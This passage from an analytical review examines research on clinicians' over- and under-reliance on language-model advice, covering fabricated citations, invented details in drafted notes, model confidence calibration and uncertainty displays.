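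All 22 surviving transcripts from the GPT-4 group show that the physicians used the tool. They may have seen good suggestions and preferred their own ideas, which would be under-reliance. Or they may never have seen answers as good as those that gave the model its 92% when it worked alone. The researchers had refined the prompt for the model's solo attempts, whereas the physicians wrote their own prompts, and many had little practice. Fourteen of the 50 had used the model once or never before the trial. As Sánchez notes, the trial did not test any of the proposed explanations.

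*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of under-reliance because the researchers examined what the model had told each physician. In their randomized study, 101 US generalists each wrote management plans for six cases adapted from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. They handled two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resources they chose, including AI. The researchers did not plant errors. They scored each plan on whether it included the appropriate actions and avoided harmful ones, giving more weight to serious consequences.

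Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but below many AI systems working alone. When they used the AI, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case. The transcripts contained many appropriate recommendations that physicians left out of their plans. If physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and the model as they had used it.

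Some of these omissions may have been harmless. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automated grader often marked an action as missing when a plan implied it but didn't state it. Many of the AI systems' omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which physicians may also not think to write down. The specialists who rated the actions also ignored costs to the health system, so a busy doctor could reasonably leave out a low-value test that would have improved the score. The study therefore probably overstates how much useful advice physicians failed to use.

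Following the AI completely would not have been safe either. Wu and colleagues found that applying the recommendations directly could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a physician who checked only what the model recommended would have missed most of them.

### How the share of errors changes the result

The same physicians could appear to benefit from AI in one study and suffer from it in another without changing how they respond to advice. Let g be the gain in accuracy from correct advice, h the loss from incorrect advice, and w the share of advice that is incorrect. The average effect of the AI is then:

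(1 − w) × g − w × h

Suppose, with invented figures, that physicians are right 65% of the time alone, 80% with correct advice and 40% with incorrect advice. Correct advice then raises accuracy by 15 points (g), and incorrect advice lowers it by 25 points (h). If half of the advice is wrong, as in the breast-imaging study, the AI lowers average accuracy by five points. If 5% is wrong, it raises average accuracy by 13 points. The AI has no net effect on average accuracy when the share of wrong advice is g ÷ (g + h), or 37.5%.

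A trial with many planted errors is therefore a poor way to estimate a tool's average effect in practice. Serious over-reliance can also go unnoticed in a trial of an accurate tool. In the second case, the physicians are still right only 40% of the time when the advice is wrong. The consultation study in Spain is useful because it reports both the overall gain and how clinicians responded to wrong suggestions.

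Participants who see three bad recommendations in six cases are also fairly likely to become suspicious, whereas clinicians may check less when errors are rare. Experiments with frequent errors may therefore underestimate how readily clinicians accept a rare one. If accuracy with wrong advice fell to 20% in the example, the AI would still raise average accuracy by 12 points at an error rate of 5%, but the few patients affected by an error would be much worse off.

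The experiments also differed in whether clinicians answered before they saw the advice. The dermatology physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues answered first, yet they gave up about a third of their right answers when the model was wrong and kept about a third of their wrong answers when it was right. Answering first may protect good judgements, but it can also make people keep bad ones. In the breast-imaging study, the AI's estimate was part of the case, so a junior resident had no earlier answer to defend. That may have made the estimate more influential, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to show the effect of order.

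### From vignettes to real clinics

Physicians in an experiment know that no patient will suffer from a mistake. This could make them less careful than usual, but knowing that somebody will grade their answers could make them more careful. Evidence from clinical practice avoids this problem, though it is harder to tell what caused a decision.

Clinicians sometimes followed incorrect computer advice before language models existed. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of computer readings of electrocardiograms that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots. Clinicians evidently caught the error in most cases, perhaps because they could compare the diagnosis with the tracing.

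The largest test in real clinics had a more reassuring result. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, studied 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients first talked to PreA, a chatbot that took their history and wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and tests. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on the report before seeing the patient.

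To look for copying, Tao and colleagues tested whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of patients who had used PreA from those of patients who had not. It performed no better than chance (P = 0.81). They also found no significant differences in five areas, including diagnosis, test ordering and treatment. They call this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the model's content.

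That conclusion is too strong. The test could have detected wholesale copying of the chatbot's wording or a general shift in what doctors diagnosed and ordered, but it was much less suited to detecting a doctor who followed an occasional wrong suggestion. Suppose PreA's diagnosis was right in 95% of cases and specialists always adopted it. Most of their notes would look like those of competent doctors working alone, and the test could easily miss the 5% with errors.

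Other results from the trial don't rule out that PreA's reports influenced specialists. The report and the specialist's note agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases. Across history, diagnosis and tests, they disagreed in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, and in the rest the specialist had left that part of the note blank. This agreement could mean that specialists accepted the suggestions or that they reached the same conclusions independently. Sixty-three of the 111 specialists named the preliminary diagnoses as one of PreA's most valuable features, so many were at least paying attention to the suggestions. To find out whether specialists followed incorrect suggestions, researchers would need to identify the reports with errors and compare the resulting diagnoses with those of specialists who had not seen the reports.

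### Wrong conclusions and invented facts

Researchers do not always distinguish incorrect advice from fabrication. The Pakistani trial's registration, in Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, uses "hallucinations" for the deliberate errors, and Dusunceli Atman and colleagues use "AI hallucinations" for erroneous outputs in general. But both studies measured how physicians responded to faulty recommendations or risk estimates, not how many noticed an invented detail about a patient.

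The findings on experience may not extend to fabrications, because medical knowledge does little to help doctors spot an invented line such as "no known drug allergies". Experienced doctors might still do better if they have learned which details to verify, but these experiments don't test that.

Invented facts could also make bad advice harder to catch. A physician who doubts a diagnosis will usually look at the evidence for it. If the model has supported a wrong diagnosis with an invented laboratory result, the reasoning may look sound, and the physician has to check the record to find the problem. Checking is unusually easy in vignettes because they put everything known about the patient on a page or two. In a real clinic, the physician may have to search hundreds of notes to establish that nobody ordered the test.

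## Do citations and explanations help clinicians judge an answer?

A doctor who doubts a model's statement needs something outside the text to compare it with. Citations seem to provide this, but in a study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatology physicians read the cited passages and still gave up right answers for wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues write that many people treat citations as the main safeguard against model errors in medicine because they assume a displayed source invites the reader to check it. The study gives reason to doubt that assumption.

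### How a model attaches a citation

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the usual design of a retrieval-augmented model. Developers cut the source texts into short passages and use an embedding model to turn each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages whose lists are closest to the question's, and adds those passages to the prompt. The language model then generates its answer word by word as usual.

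To answer the physicians' questions, CORA, the system in the dermatology study, searched 72 European guidelines and a standard textbook. A controlling model planned the search and could split a question into two or three narrower ones. The software fetched the 50 closest passages, and the controlling model checked whether they were sufficient. If not, it rewrote the query and searched again, for up to three rounds. Another program then ranked the results and passed the best ten, each numbered, to the model that wrote the answer. The prompt instructed that model to use only those passages and to list the numbers of those it used.

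None of these steps tests whether a cited passage contains the claim beside it. The search ranks passages by similarity of meaning, and a passage that says ramipril often causes a cough will score about the same as one that says it rarely does. The model also generates the passage numbers as text, so it can cite passage 4 merely because that passage discusses the right disease.

Retrieval can still make answers more accurate, particularly from weaker models. Chanda and colleagues tested CORA on questions from case reports that appeared after the models' training. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to 60.2% with Gemma 3, a small open model, and from 77.1% to 80.5% with GPT-5. But these figures cover only the 437 of 998 questions for which CORA classified the retrieved material as sufficient, so they don't show how accurate the answers are when the library lacks the answer.

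### Missing, unsupportive and irrelevant sources

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on tracing health information to its sources, gives three tests for a source: whether it exists, supports the specific claim, and is adequate for the user's situation. A citation can fail any of them, and finding each kind of failure requires a different kind of check.

A model without retrieval generates references from patterns in authors' names, journal titles and dates, so a reference may not match any real paper. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 did at least as well as senior trainees on a 2024 orthopaedic examination, but it fabricated or misrepresented a third of its references, including some that accompanied correct answers with sound reasoning. A doctor who finds a fake reference therefore can't conclude that the answer is wrong.

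Retrieval largely prevents made-up citations, because the software cites documents it has found. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes a test of five models on 1,200 medical questions. Four of them produced many web addresses that did not work, but GPT-4 with web search did not.

A doctor who follows a model's citation to a real paper may find that some of that paper's own references are invented. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports on an audit of 97.1 million references in biomedical papers. The audit flagged 4,046 as fabricated because their titles appeared in none of four large databases. That is only about one in 24,000 references, but the rate rose from around four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in the first weeks of 2026.

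A real source may not support the claim it is cited for. The Stanford researchers split each response into single statements and compared them with the cited sources, checking over 40,000 pairs. Even for GPT-4 with web search, up to 30% of statements had no support in any source the model gave, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one such statement. One response recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. The cited source discussed only biphasic devices, which send current in both directions and use less energy. A reader who clicked the link would have found a real page about defibrillator doses and could have missed the error without noticing the type of device.

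Those models are now old, but newer ones may have the same problem. The emergency physician Sam Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, cites a study of medical assessments by GPT-3.5, o3-mini and GPT-5 in which evidence supported only 60% to 65% of the output. Surprisingly, models released years apart did about equally well. Ashoo doesn't say how the study defined support, so the figures can't be compared directly with Stanford's.

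A source can support a claim to different degrees. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a paper on checking medical claims from social media, grades evidence on a scale from "refutes" to "supports", with "inconclusive" in the middle and partial grades on either side. It has a separate category for claims with no relevant studies. A trial that found a benefit in men under 50 partially supports a claim that the treatment benefits adults. A numbered citation link looks the same whether the source supports the claim, partially supports it or refutes it.

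Finally, a source can support a claim that is wrong for the patient. Suppose the doctor in the cough consultation asks a model what to do, and it answers that a cough after a viral infection usually clears without treatment, citing a real guideline that supports this. But the patient takes ramipril, which may be causing her cough. Ashoo describes a broader version of the problem, in which a model summarises several studies accurately but draws the wrong conclusion from them together. To find that error, a physician may have to work through the whole argument again, which removes much of the reason for using the model. He adds that there is little direct evidence on how well physicians find such errors when every citation is accurate.

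### When a wrong answer seems to have support

Chanda and colleagues recorded physicians' decisions and their ratings of each citation. The 46 participants came from 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. Before they could revise an answer, they had to rate each passage CORA cited, choosing "supports" or "does not support".

The researchers tried to make these ratings depend on the text alone. Above every rating, they reminded physicians to judge support separately from whether they believed the answer. They hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that reputation would not influence the physicians, and they used a model to highlight the relevant sentences without showing it which answer CORA had chosen. The invitations did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

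Overall, the physicians' RAIR (64.3%) and RSR (64.6%) were almost identical, but both depended heavily on how the physicians had judged the citations:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician corrected the answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

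When a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians usually adopted the answer, whether or not it was correct. They gave up 17 correct answers for incorrect advice, and in 15 of those cases a citation seemed to support the advice.

The study can't show that the citations caused the difference, because it didn't assign supportive citations at random. The physicians judged support themselves, after seeing CORA's answer. Despite the reminders, a physician who already doubted the first answer, or who found CORA's more convincing, may have been more willing to call a passage supportive. The rating would then partly reflect a change of mind that had already begun. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it doesn't show how often physicians would have deferred to the answer alone.

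The two RSR groups are also small, with 23 and 25 decisions, so one decision changes either percentage by about four points. The 95% confidence intervals are 17.2% to 52.6% and 79.2% to 100%. They are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the size of the gap is quite uncertain.

Other research suggests that citations can influence people regardless of content. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations raised people's stated trust in generated answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. The participants were not medical experts, and stated trust is not the same as a clinical decision. But because the choice of citations did not depend on the participants' opinions, the experiment is stronger evidence that citations cause people to report more trust.

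Perceived support was nevertheless a useful sign. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians saw a supportive citation, compared with 65.8% of the others. These percentages imply 24 wrong answers, 13 without apparent support and 11 with it. A physician who trusted every answer with apparent support would usually be right but would miss nearly half of CORA's errors.

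The 92% in the table also overstates how well the physicians did. It comes from 75 disagreements in which no citation seemed supportive and either the physician or CORA was right. CORA was right in 50 of them, so even here the physicians would have done better by copying it. They were so reluctant to follow it that they finished with the right answer in only 40, keeping 23 right answers and correcting 17 wrong ones. The other 33 wrong answers stayed in place. In a clinic, a doctor who disagreed with a poorly supported answer could consult another source, but participants in the study were told not to.

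Chanda and colleagues blame the display for making wrong answers look grounded, not the physicians' judgement of the citations. That seems too generous to the physicians. As the paper points out, no source could truly have supported an incorrect answer, so a physician who called one supportive had misjudged it. The display did make this mistake easy, since a passage on the right disease and the right drug can look like proof.

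The conditions may also have encouraged more careful reading than a clinic would. Physicians had to rate every passage before continuing, and the relevant sentences were highlighted. A busy doctor may not open any of the links in an answer. To separate the effects, Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that presents both right and wrong answers with supporting evidence, evidence that only matches the topic, contradicting evidence, or no citations.

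### Can physicians recognise an invented finding?

The citation study, like most of the experiments so far, tested incorrect advice. A survey in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* comes closer to testing fabrication. Yesil (2026), in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, reports that 20 emergency medicine and trauma surgery physicians at four German hospitals each read four abstracts written by GPT-5. Half contained accurate claims, and half contained deliberately false claims with plausible explanations. The physicians rated each abstract and said whether they would act on it.

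The physicians intended to act on 31 of the 40 accurate abstracts (78%) and 23 of the 40 false ones (58%). They rated the accuracy of the accurate abstracts at 3.15 and of the false ones at 2.88, a difference that was not statistically significant. They were 1.35 times as likely to intend to act on an accurate abstract as on a false one, but the confidence interval ran from 0.98 to 1.85, so it is unclear whether the physicians could tell the two apart at all.

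Yesil notes that only 57% of the abstracts physicians would have acted on were accurate. That figure depends on the share of false abstracts, which the survey set at half. If 5% were false and physicians reacted in the same way, about 96% of the abstracts they acted on would be accurate. They would still act on more than half of the false ones, however, and those could affect patients.

He blames polished writing, but the survey is poor evidence for this. The same model wrote the accurate and the false abstracts, and physicians gave the two sets almost identical scores for grammar and structure. To test the effect of polish, researchers would have to present the same false claim in good and bad prose. Physicians' intention to act on an abstract was unrelated to its grammar score but was related to its scores for structure, precision and accuracy. The link with accuracy is unsurprising, since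 it only shows that physicians preferred to act on abstracts they considered accurate.

A simpler explanation is that an abstract gives a reader very little to check. A physician can ask whether the claim fits what is already known, but new research often doesn't fit, and a plausible mechanism can make a false result seem reasonable. The most useful check is to look for the paper and its data. The survey measured only intentions, so it doesn't show how many physicians would have looked for them before treating anybody. Each physician also read only two false abstracts, so the results could depend heavily on the topics.

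Clinicians may be even worse at detecting invented details elsewhere. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians detected 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians found none. The junior clinicians detected no more when the clinical stakes were higher. The encounters were simulated, and Ashoo notes that experienced physicians might do better.

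### What an explanation adds

Developers also try to help clinicians judge an output by adding an explanation. In medical imaging, the explanation is often a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the result. With a language model, it is usually a paragraph of reasons.

Heatmaps have not done much to protect clinicians from AI errors. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), who gave clinicians vignettes with systematically biased AI recommendations. The recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In a chest X-ray study that Chanda and colleagues cite, heatmap-style explanations made radiologists defer faster to both correct and incorrect AI diagnoses.

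An explanation may add little even when the AI's prediction helps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a visual explanation. The additional gain from the explanation was not statistically significant.

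One reason may be that clinicians need to know why an area of the lung suggests pneumonia rather than fluid, while a heatmap shows only which pixels affected the output. It can highlight exactly the right area even when the diagnosis is wrong.

Written reasons address the diagnosis, but they can make people accept it too readily. According to Bokov and colleagues, Umerenkov and colleagues (2023) found that a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained non-trivial errors. This result alone doesn't show whether physicians' decisions got worse, because that depends on whether the added agreement was mostly with correct diagnoses.

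A model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer. Bokov and colleagues cite evidence that the stated reasoning can justify a decision after the fact and leave out the information that determined it. If the doctor asked the scribe why the cough note has an allergy line, the model might well support that fabrication with another, replying that the patient denied having any allergies.

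Information about a system's quality can have a similar effect. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain (2024) showed physicians 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, with predictions from a machine-learning model and results from a simulated trial. Physicians rated the model as more reliable after reading about its quality. Most could not describe how it had been validated, so the mere presence of the information seems to have reassured them.

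### What would make a citation a real check?

A citation helps a reader find errors only if it looks different beside a false statement than beside a true one. Numbered links after every sentence look the same either way, because a model can attach one to anything. It could help to show the exact passage cited, to link each line of a clinical note to its source in the patient's record, and to check whether the sources support the answer in a separate step from writing it.

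Showing the passage makes a check cheaper. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* illustrates why this matters.

The physicians interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* described checking whether a model's references came from a reliable source, which gave them a sense of security. But a reliable source may not contain the claim it is cited for, and a reader can't tell from its name alone. If the cited passage is on the screen, the reader can compare it with the claim in seconds.

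*Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) is a randomised study of 30 urologists that compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a retrieval-augmented chatbot that shows references within the answer and previews of the source text. Over ten rounds of cancer cases, UroBot scored 84% for the verifiability of its sources, compared with 35% for ChatGPT, and 73% for correct recommendations, compared with 50%. Of ChatGPT's citations, 28% were outdated or led to nothing, and 83% did not name a specific section.

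The two chatbots differed in much more than their previews. UroBot was clearly easier to check, but it also gave better answers, and the urologists may have preferred it for either reason. The reported results cover correctness, verifiability and trust, but not how often urologists rejected UroBot's wrong recommendations. About a quarter of its recommendations were wrong.

Atomic fact-checking splits an answer into single claims and compares each with the source documents. A recommendation to give a drug at a certain dose for six months becomes separate claims about the drug, the dose and the duration, so a correct drug can't make an invented dose seem credible. *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 356 clinicians, in which this method raised the share who expressed trust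 in cancer treatment recommendations from 26.9% to 66.5%. More traditional ways of explaining the recommendations had smaller effects.

The increase in trust shows better calibration only if trust rose more for correct recommendations than for wrong ones, and the headline result doesn't separate the two. The distinction matters because, in the citation study, apparent support was associated with better decisions when CORA was right and worse decisions when it was wrong.

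For drafted notes and summaries, the relevant source is the patient's record. A scribe could link each line to the moment in the recording where somebody said it. "Dry cough for three weeks" would link to the patient's description. If nobody mentioned allergies, "no known drug allergies" should have no link, and the doctor would know to check it. With such links, the general practitioner in Shenzhen who suspected his assistant of inventing an MRI finding could have opened the neurologist's note without searching for it.

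Such links could fail as other citations do. If the patient mentioned hay fever, the software might link the allergy line to that remark, which is about allergies but not drugs. A link to an earlier note is also weak evidence if a scribe drafted that note too. The link should lead to the original source of the fact, such as the recording or the laboratory result.

Software could also check whether sources support each statement before the doctor sees the text. The Stanford researchers adapted GPT-4 to make this judgment, and it agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 1,000 statements in a set of notes have no support, and that a checker flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 65 statements, 16 of them correctly. The doctor would have 65 statements to examine instead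 of 1,000, but about three out of four flags would be false alarms, and clinicians who are used to irrelevant drug alerts might soon ignore them. The checker would also miss four unsupported statements, which would then appear to have been verified.

A checker is more useful if it isn't prone to the same errors as the model that wrote the answer. If the same model writes a line about a patient's allergies and then judges it, whatever made the line seem probable when it was written may make it seem probable again. Chanda and colleagues also suggest that systems warn readers when the search found little, and indicate whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject. They would also like to test a required check before a physician revises an answer.

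All of these measures apply only to statements that are in the text. They can't reveal that the cough note leaves out the patient's weight loss, because the note has no line about it to link to the conversation. To catch omissions, the software would have to highlight parts of the conversation that the note doesn't reflect. It would also need to distinguish weight loss from small talk, or the doctor would have another long list to read.

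## Does displaying uncertainty help?

Software could save doctors some reading by marking the statements most likely to be wrong. The wording of the cough note doesn't make the allergy line stand out, but a doctor might look at it more closely if it appeared in grey or had "55%" beside it. This would help only if the software marked the right lines and doctors still noticed the marks after months of use.

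### Where an uncertainty signal comes from

The simplest source for an uncertainty display is the model's own text. A developer can instruct the model to end each answer with a confidence percentage, or to open doubtful answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure". The model generates the percentage like any other text, so "90%" need not be based on any measurement.

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, derived confidence figures from these token probabilities in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescaled them to add up to 100%. For questions with short written answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the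 probability of "true".

A token probability measures how expected a word is, which can differ from how well the evidence supports it. A stock phrase such as "no known drug allergies" would get a high probability whether or not anybody discussed allergies. For a drafted note, it may work better to ask the model a true-or-false question, provided the prompt includes the transcript and the question is whether the line appears there.

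Software can also put the same question to a model several times and compare the answers. Semantic entropy measures how much they disagree. The software groups answers by meaning, so that two ways of writing the same date count as one answer, and works out the share of answers in each group (pᵢ):

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If every answer means the same thing, the entropy is 0. DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai and colleagues three different birthdays, so each has a share of one third and the entropy is 1.58, the maximum for three answers. A user who saw that figure would have good reason to distrust all three dates. But if a model filled in the allergy line of the cough note with the same stock phrase in every draft, the entropy for that line would be near 0, and the invention would look safe.

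Several different models may disagree on a question that one model answers consistently. Developers can have them all answer the question, or have them rate one model's answer. The comparison is informative only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If they all learned an outdated dose from similar training text, their agreement adds very little evidence that the dose is correct.

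### Measuring model calibration

Model calibration is the match between the confidence a model states and how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the share of answers in each bin:

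ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

If a model marks 100 answers "90% sure" and 70 of them are right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 20 points. If those are its only answers, its expected calibration error (ECE) is also 20 points. If the model marks another 100 answers "60% sure" and 60 are right, that group has no gap, and the ECE for all 200 answers is 10 points. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so overconfidence in one group doesn't cancel underconfidence in another.

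A confidence figure can have a low ECE without being useful. A model that is right 74% of the time and marks every answer "74% sure" has an ECE of zero, but the figure doesn't help a doctor choose which answers to check. Trust based on it would have no resolution in Lee and See's sense. Researchers therefore often also report the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every right answer has a higher figure than every wrong one.

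### How well models judge their own medical answers

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, gave 12 models 655 questions from medical licensing examinations, each in three wordings. The prompt asked for an answer and a confidence percentage for each of the four options. Averaged over the 12 models, confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. Six of the models show the range:

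| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4% | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

The weaker models tended to state higher confidence, and two of those in the table were slightly more confident when they were wrong. Omar and colleagues name GPT-4o as the model with the largest difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, at 5.4 points, although their own figures put Llama-3-70B's at 5.9. Both differences are too small to be much use. GPT-4o's confidence had a standard deviation of 14 to 16 points among both right and wrong answers, so an answer given with 62% confidence could easily be either.

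*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026), a more recent preprint, reports more encouraging calibration results on ordinary examination questions. It tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. GPT-5 answered 82.8% correctly with an average stated confidence of 80.9%, and its ECE was only 4 points. The ECE was about 12 points for GPT-4o and 49 points for Mistral-7B, a small open model that was right half the time but almost always close to 100% confident.

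The researchers then replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19.2% of the time. Its average confidence fell to 69.1%, and its ECE rose to 60 points. GPT-4o chose the option more often, 38.2% of the time, but also gave a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence on 42.8% of the questions, compared with 18.6% for GPT-5. A doctor who saw the models' confidence scores would therefore have had somewhat more warning of errors from GPT-5, even though it made more of them.

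Tahermazandarani and colleagues treat every other choice as a hallucination. That is a little harsh, because the question still contained all its clinical details and a model might reasonably have picked the best remaining option. Still, the test resembles the cough note more than an ordinary examination does, because in both cases the model should indicate that something is missing but tends to fill the gap instead.

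Token probabilities gave a much better warning than stated confidence for one model, but not for another. When the right option was removed, the small open model LLaMA-3-8B stated an average confidence of 97%, while its token probabilities implied 28%, close to the 25% that an even split among four options would give. GPT-4o's token probabilities implied 88%, slightly more than the 86% it stated, when only 38% of its choices were correct. The researchers could not obtain token probabilities for GPT-5 because the developer's interface doesn't provide them, and a hospital that buys access to such a model would have the same difficulty.

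They also tried adding warnings to the prompt, such as a note that some clinical details might be missing. GPT-5's confidence hardly changed, which they interpreted as a failure to recognise uncertainty. That interpretation seems too harsh, because the warnings did not remove any details and accuracy hardly changed either. A large drop in confidence would therefore have made the model's calibration worse.

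A model's stated confidence may be least informative for unusual patients. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), Maximin Lange, who studies language models at King's College London, says he and his colleagues saw models give fluent recommendations for patients unlike any in the models' training data, with the same numerical confidence as for a textbook case. He said this in an interview and didn't give a count of how often it happened. If it is common, a hospital couldn't assume that a model with a low ECE on examination questions would be as well calibrated for patients with three rare conditions.

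Neither set of measurements includes a model released in 2026, so the calibration of the newest models on clinical questions remains unclear. An April 2026 study by Mass General Brigham, a US health system, offers indirect evidence. Medical Economics reports that the study tested 21 models, including the latest versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on 29 vignettes presented in stages. Given complete information, the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they failed to produce an adequate differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms) more than 80% of the time. Physicians commonly express uncertainty through that list, so a model that drops alternatives too early obscures its uncertainty, whatever percentage it gives for the remaining diagnosis.

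### How readers respond to words and percentages

Even a well-calibrated model may leave its readers poorly informed. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants read a model's answer with its usual explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Their estimates distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUC of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for estimates computed from the models' token probabilities. The token probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful, and the usual explanations left most of it out. On multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right.

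A further experiment used explanations of three lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A clinician might similarly be more inclined to believe a diagnosis with four paragraphs of reasoning than the same diagnosis in one line.

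Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's token probabilities. They kept only the responses in which the two happened to match, so that "I am not sure" went with low-probability answers. Participants' estimates became better calibrated, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones more successfully, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They had agreed with the model in 82% of responses, and when they overruled it they were right only 33% of the time, less often than the model on the same questions.

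The 301 participants were lay people recruited through a US online panel, and most had no expertise in the subjects of the questions. Physicians might benefit more, because when they learn that a diagnosis is doubtful, they can often think of another or order a test. The analysis also combined responses after the fact. No participant used a system whose wording reliably matched its probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would learn to rely on one.

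Phrases that sound alike can have quite different effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often users relied on an answer according to the words that introduced it:

| Words before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
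| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages for all the phrases are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between neighbouring rows may be chance. The low figure for "I'm not sure" matters more because chat models used this phrase far more often than any other to weaken an answer. If a model is still right 60% of the time when it writes those words, users who reject 96% of such answers are rejecting many correct ones, which is under-reliance.

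*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment on medical questions, a preregistered study of 404 people. Expressions of uncertainty, particularly first-person ones like the title, reduced over-reliance and made participants' own answers more accurate. This goes further than the result from Steyvers and colleagues, since decisions improved as well as beliefs. However, the experiment concerned users in general rather than clinicians.

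Expressing uncertainty can improve decisions only if a model does it at different rates for right and wrong answers, or if people were accepting too many answers to begin with. A model that hedged every answer would make users more cautious about the correct ones too. Microsoft's design guidance recommends phrases like those in the experiment, but the company also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with a system's actual users. In a hospital, that would mean testing them with clinicians working at their normal pace.

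### A traffic light for physicians

The closest test with physicians is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026). In an earlier trial, the same Pakistani group found that deliberate errors in ChatGPT's advice lowered physicians' scores, and here they tested whether displaying uncertainty could limit this effect. Seventy-two physicians trained in using language models assessed six vignettes and could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations.

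The comparison group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues whenever they opened a recommendation. The first, at the top of the panel, was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was meant to set expectations. The second was a confidence score for that recommendation, with a red, orange or green light.

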